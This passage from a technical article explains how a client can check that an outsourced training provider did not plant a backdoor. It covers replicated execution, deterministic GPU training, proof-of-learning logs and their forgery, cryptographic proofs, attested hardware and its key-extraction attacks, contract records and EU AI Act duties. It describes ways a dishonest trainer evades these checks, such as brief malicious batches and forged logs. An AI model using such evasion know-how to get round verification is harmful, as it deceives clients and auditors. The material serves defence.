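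$$\min_{X_i}\; \big\lVert \nabla_\theta L(\hat{X}) - \nabla_\theta L(X_i) \big\rVert$$

On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked on 91% of images on average when the attacker could see the model during training, compared with over 99% for ordinary poisoning. Without that access, the best average was 68%. The trigger was a large flag-like pattern, and another, made of white lines, never exceeded 34%. The attack also repeats some images and omits others, rather than only reordering the data, and a log of the images in each batch would show this.

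The trainer's random numbers need checking too, because the random-feature backdoor can be planted by tampering with them alone. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three remedies: the client supplies the random numbers, the trainer proves that it drew them properly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them together. The first is the simplest for most clients.

### Replicated execution

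In Jia and colleagues' method, one provider does the whole training job and other providers repeat parts of it. The client divides the job into sub-runs of $k$ steps, and the first provider returns the weights after each one. For some sub-runs, the client sends the same starting weights and instructions to the other providers and compares the resulting models.

Honest providers return slightly different models because of randomness and hardware, but the models should behave alike. A backdoored model has learned a second task. To measure the resulting difference in behavior, the client uses a tool called Zest, which calculates the distance between two models by comparing how they respond when parts of sample images are hidden. The distances between honest models form a tight cluster. If too few of a provider's distances fit that cluster, a statistical test flags the provider.

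The method assumes that:

- the client has access to several providers and can estimate the minimum share of honest ones;
- dishonest providers do not cooperate or use the same backdoor;
- the client specifies the data, architecture, hyperparameters and training algorithm.

In the main experiments, eight of 16 servers were honest and the other eight each planted a different backdoor. Across 15 settings, the method classified 239 of 240 servers correctly. It caught all 120 malicious servers and wrongly flagged one honest server. The paper's abstract gives 99.6% as the share of malicious providers correctly identified, but that figure is the accuracy across all servers, including honest ones.

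Jia and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the method. These attackers could evade a direct comparison of weights by lowering their learning rate, but they could not evade Zest, even when they trained their models to imitate a clean model on Zest's own sample images.

The main practical difficulty is finding enough providers. The standard test needed about six honest providers to stay above 95% accuracy, and each provider receives a copy of the client's data. A client with only three providers can send each of them the same job five times. This worked when one of the three was dishonest, but it would probably fail if two were. The method also does not yet cover models that generate text or images, because Zest works only on classifiers.

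The extra cost, with $m$ replicated sub-runs and $n$ providers, is

$$m \cdot k \cdot (n-1) \text{ training steps}$$

The CIFAR-10 job had 45 sub-runs of 2,000 steps each, or 90,000 steps. Running one sub-run with eight providers instead of one would add 14,000 steps, about 16% of the job. Doing this for all 45 would add seven times the compute of the original training, plus a smaller amount to compare the models.

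### How many steps to check

Suppose a client independently selects 1% of all training steps for replication, and 300 steps are malicious. The probability of checking at least one malicious step is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$$

Checking a malicious step is useful only if the client recognizes it as malicious. If the comparison recognizes half of the malicious steps it examines, the probability of catching the trainer falls to 78%:

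$$1 - (1 - 0.01 \times 0.5)^{300} \approx 78\%$$

If it recognizes only one in ten, the probability is 26%.

The number of malicious steps matters just as much. In Shumailov and colleagues' experiments, most models learned the trigger after three to five specially chosen batches. If five steps are malicious and the client checks a random 1% of all steps, it has only a 5% chance of checking at least one malicious step.

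The odds also change if the client replicates whole sub-runs. If all 300 malicious steps fall within one of the 45 sub-runs and the client replicates one at random, the chance of picking the sub-run that contains them is 1 in 45, or 2.2%. The client would have to replicate 43 sub-runs to raise that chance to 95%. If the malicious steps are spread over every sub-run, any sub-run the client replicates will contain some.

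An attacker who acts only briefly also takes a risk, because later training on clean data may erase the backdoor. Jia and colleagues point out that the main provider does not know how many sub-runs remain, so it cannot easily wait for the last one. The client should keep that number secret and always check the final sub-run. A clean result there would not clear the earlier sub-runs. When the researchers gave honest servers an already backdoored model, the method correctly classified the servers as honest.

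### Making honest runs match exactly

Malicious steps are harder to recognize because honest providers can return different weights for the same training run, since different hardware rounds and adds numbers differently. *Hawkeye* (2026) gives an example in which the same calculation produces 0 on one Nvidia GPU and 0.0020 on another. Over thousands of steps, such differences can lead to noticeably different models.

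*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) removes the differences between GPUs by calculating at higher precision than the model needs and then rounding. Rounding fails when two results lie on either side of a rounding boundary. If one GPU gets 0.4999 and another 0.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 0 and 1. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded in such cases, and the auditor copies its choice. With this method, three types of Nvidia GPU produced identical weights for ResNet-50 and for GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters.

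If the auditor's result differs from the trainer's, they compare short fingerprints of their saved weights, halving the search range each time until they find where the runs diverged. For 100,000 checkpoints, this takes about 17 comparisons. The client can then show a court or another expert the exact step in dispute.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) instead fixes the order of every addition, so that all hardware gives the same result. Two or more providers run the whole job. If they disagree, the client recomputes only the first operation where they differ, which takes little computing power. The client gets the correct model as long as at least one provider is honest, a much weaker requirement than six honest providers out of eight. If every provider is dishonest, the client may accept a bad model.

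Fixing the order made training about 60% slower on a Llama model with one billion parameters. Hiring two providers at that speed would cost 3.2 times as much as one ordinary run. Most of the researchers work for Gensyn, a company that offers model training on other people's hardware, so an independent measurement would be useful.

### Logs, proofs and attested hardware

Other methods try to avoid repeating the whole run.

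| Method | What it proves | Cost | Known weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning log | The saved weights roughly follow from the stated data and steps | Storing many copies of the weights and repeating part of the run | Attackers can forge logs that pass |
| Cryptographic proof | The trainer ran a stated algorithm, on specific data if the proof covers them | At least 10,000 times the cost of the computation, according to Arun and colleagues | Attackers may choose the random numbers unless the proof covers them |
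| Attested hardware | A particular program ran on a genuine protected processor | Slower training | Attackers can extract secret keys from the hardware |

*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) explains that a proof-of-learning log contains the training data, the weights at regular intervals and a list of the examples used in between. A verifier repeats some of the intervals and accepts the log if the resulting weights are close enough to the recorded ones. The tolerance is necessary because hardware differs, but forgers can exploit it. The same paper describes forgeries that require fewer resources than earlier ones, and *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) reports that its attacks always produce a passing log. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still lists resistance to forgery as unsolved. A log is therefore useful for investigating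 a problem, but a passing log is weak evidence that no problem exists.

Cryptographic proofs are much harder to forge. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) explains that they can show, without revealing the data, that a trainer followed a public algorithm. But they do not hide the training procedure, which an AutoML provider may regard as a trade secret.

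Proofs of training take too long to produce for most neural networks. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11. Srivastava and colleagues put the time at 22 minutes for a batch of 16 images. Even at 15 minutes a step, proving 90,000 steps would take more than two and a half years.

Liang and colleagues therefore prove the finished model's score instead. The trainer commits to the weights, the auditor chooses the test questions, and the trainer proves the score without revealing the weights. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for language models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. This method would expose a false accuracy claim but not a backdoor.

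Proofs may become practical sooner for tabular data. *ZKBoost* (2026) presents a proof scheme for XGBoost, a widely used library for boosted trees. But a client can often train such a model on its own computers, which is simpler than asking for a proof.

In attested hardware, the processor encrypts the job's memory so that the machine's operator cannot read it, and signs a report of the software it loaded. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) describes how to package the code in a container, start it in a protected virtual machine and collect the report. AMD's version is already available on AWS, Azure and Google Cloud, and Intel's on Azure and Google Cloud.

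An attacker who extracts the signing key can forge these reports. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which the attacker inserts a device between a server's memory modules and their slots. Both work because the same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted. According to the paper, waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates a software-only attack that extracts the root secret behind the signing key on AMD's EPYC Milan processors.

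Having to open up the server is a serious obstacle for an outside intruder, but not for a dishonest provider that owns it. Attestation therefore protects better against intruders than against the provider. A client that relies on attestation should ask which processors the provider uses and who has physical access to them.

### Checking an AutoML job

All these methods check whether a training run followed a stated procedure, but an AutoML provider chooses that procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues consider verified training suitable for clients who buy only computing power. They say the problem is considerably harder when the provider also supplies the expertise, and they leave that case for future work.

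A client can get around part of this problem by separating the search from the final training:

1. The provider finishes the search and hands over the architecture, hyperparameters and training code. It cannot change them afterwards.
2. The client inspects the architecture and the code, especially the loss computation.
3. The client chooses a random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the examples.
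4. One provider trains the final model, and an independent one repeats all or part of the run.
5. The client accepts the model only if the results agree.

The seed should be chosen after the architecture is fixed, because a provider that knew the seed during the search could look for an architecture that is vulnerable with those starting weights.

The second step is necessary because replication cannot reveal a fault in the instructions. If the training library contains a malicious loss computation, every honest provider will run it and plant the same backdoor. Attested hardware would only confirm that the library ran.

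In Google's cost example, the final training of one model costs about $800. If two providers repeated it with Verde's 60% overhead, the total would be about $2,560, far less than the $15,000 search. But this procedure doesn't check the search. A provider could have picked the EVAS architecture, or settings that make a backdoor easy to learn, and the final runs would still match. They would also match if a contributor had poisoned the client's data, since all the providers would train on it.

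These checks make the most sense for a client that, unlike the bank with the loan classifier, has a final run too large for its own hardware. They add little for a client that takes only a hosted endpoint, since the provider could run a different model there.

### Records to demand by contract

The client needs the right records to repeat a run, and may be unable to get them after a dispute begins. The contract should require the provider to keep and hand over:

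- the final architecture, all hyperparameters and the date on which the provider fixed them;
- the complete training code, including the loss computation, with exact library versions and any pretrained weights;
- a fingerprint of the dataset after preparation, and a record of every example the provider removed, added or relabelled;
- the random seed and the list of examples in each batch;
- saved weights and optimizer state at agreed intervals;
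- the type of hardware, any rounding log, and the attestation reports if the provider uses protected hardware.

The provider should send fingerprints of the saved weights during training. This makes it harder for the provider to invent a training history afterwards, although it could still have trained dishonestly from the start. Small models need little storage. A hundred copies of ResNet-50's 23 million weights take about 9 GB at 32-bit precision. Arun and colleagues estimate that 20 copies of a language model with eight billion parameters take a few hundred gigabytes.

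The contract should also give an independent auditor the right to repeat the run, and set a deadline for the provider to answer questions. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that a trainer should fail the audit if it withholds a requested value past the deadline. Without such a rule, a dishonest provider could avoid the check by claiming to have lost the file.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate the training data (data poisoning) or the pretrained components used in training (model poisoning). The Act does not prescribe a particular check, so a client does not have to use replication or cryptographic proofs.

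The duty may fall on the client, because the Act's definition of "provider" includes a company that has an AI system developed for it and puts the system into service under its own name. A bank that commissions a model to assess individuals' creditworthiness, a use the Act classes as high-risk, could therefore be the provider even though another company trained the model. Article 25 requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply, which strengthens the client's case for demanding training records.

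These duties were due to apply to such a model from August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws. A bank that commissions a loan model now may still be using it in December 2027, so it should put the record-keeping terms in the contract before training starts.
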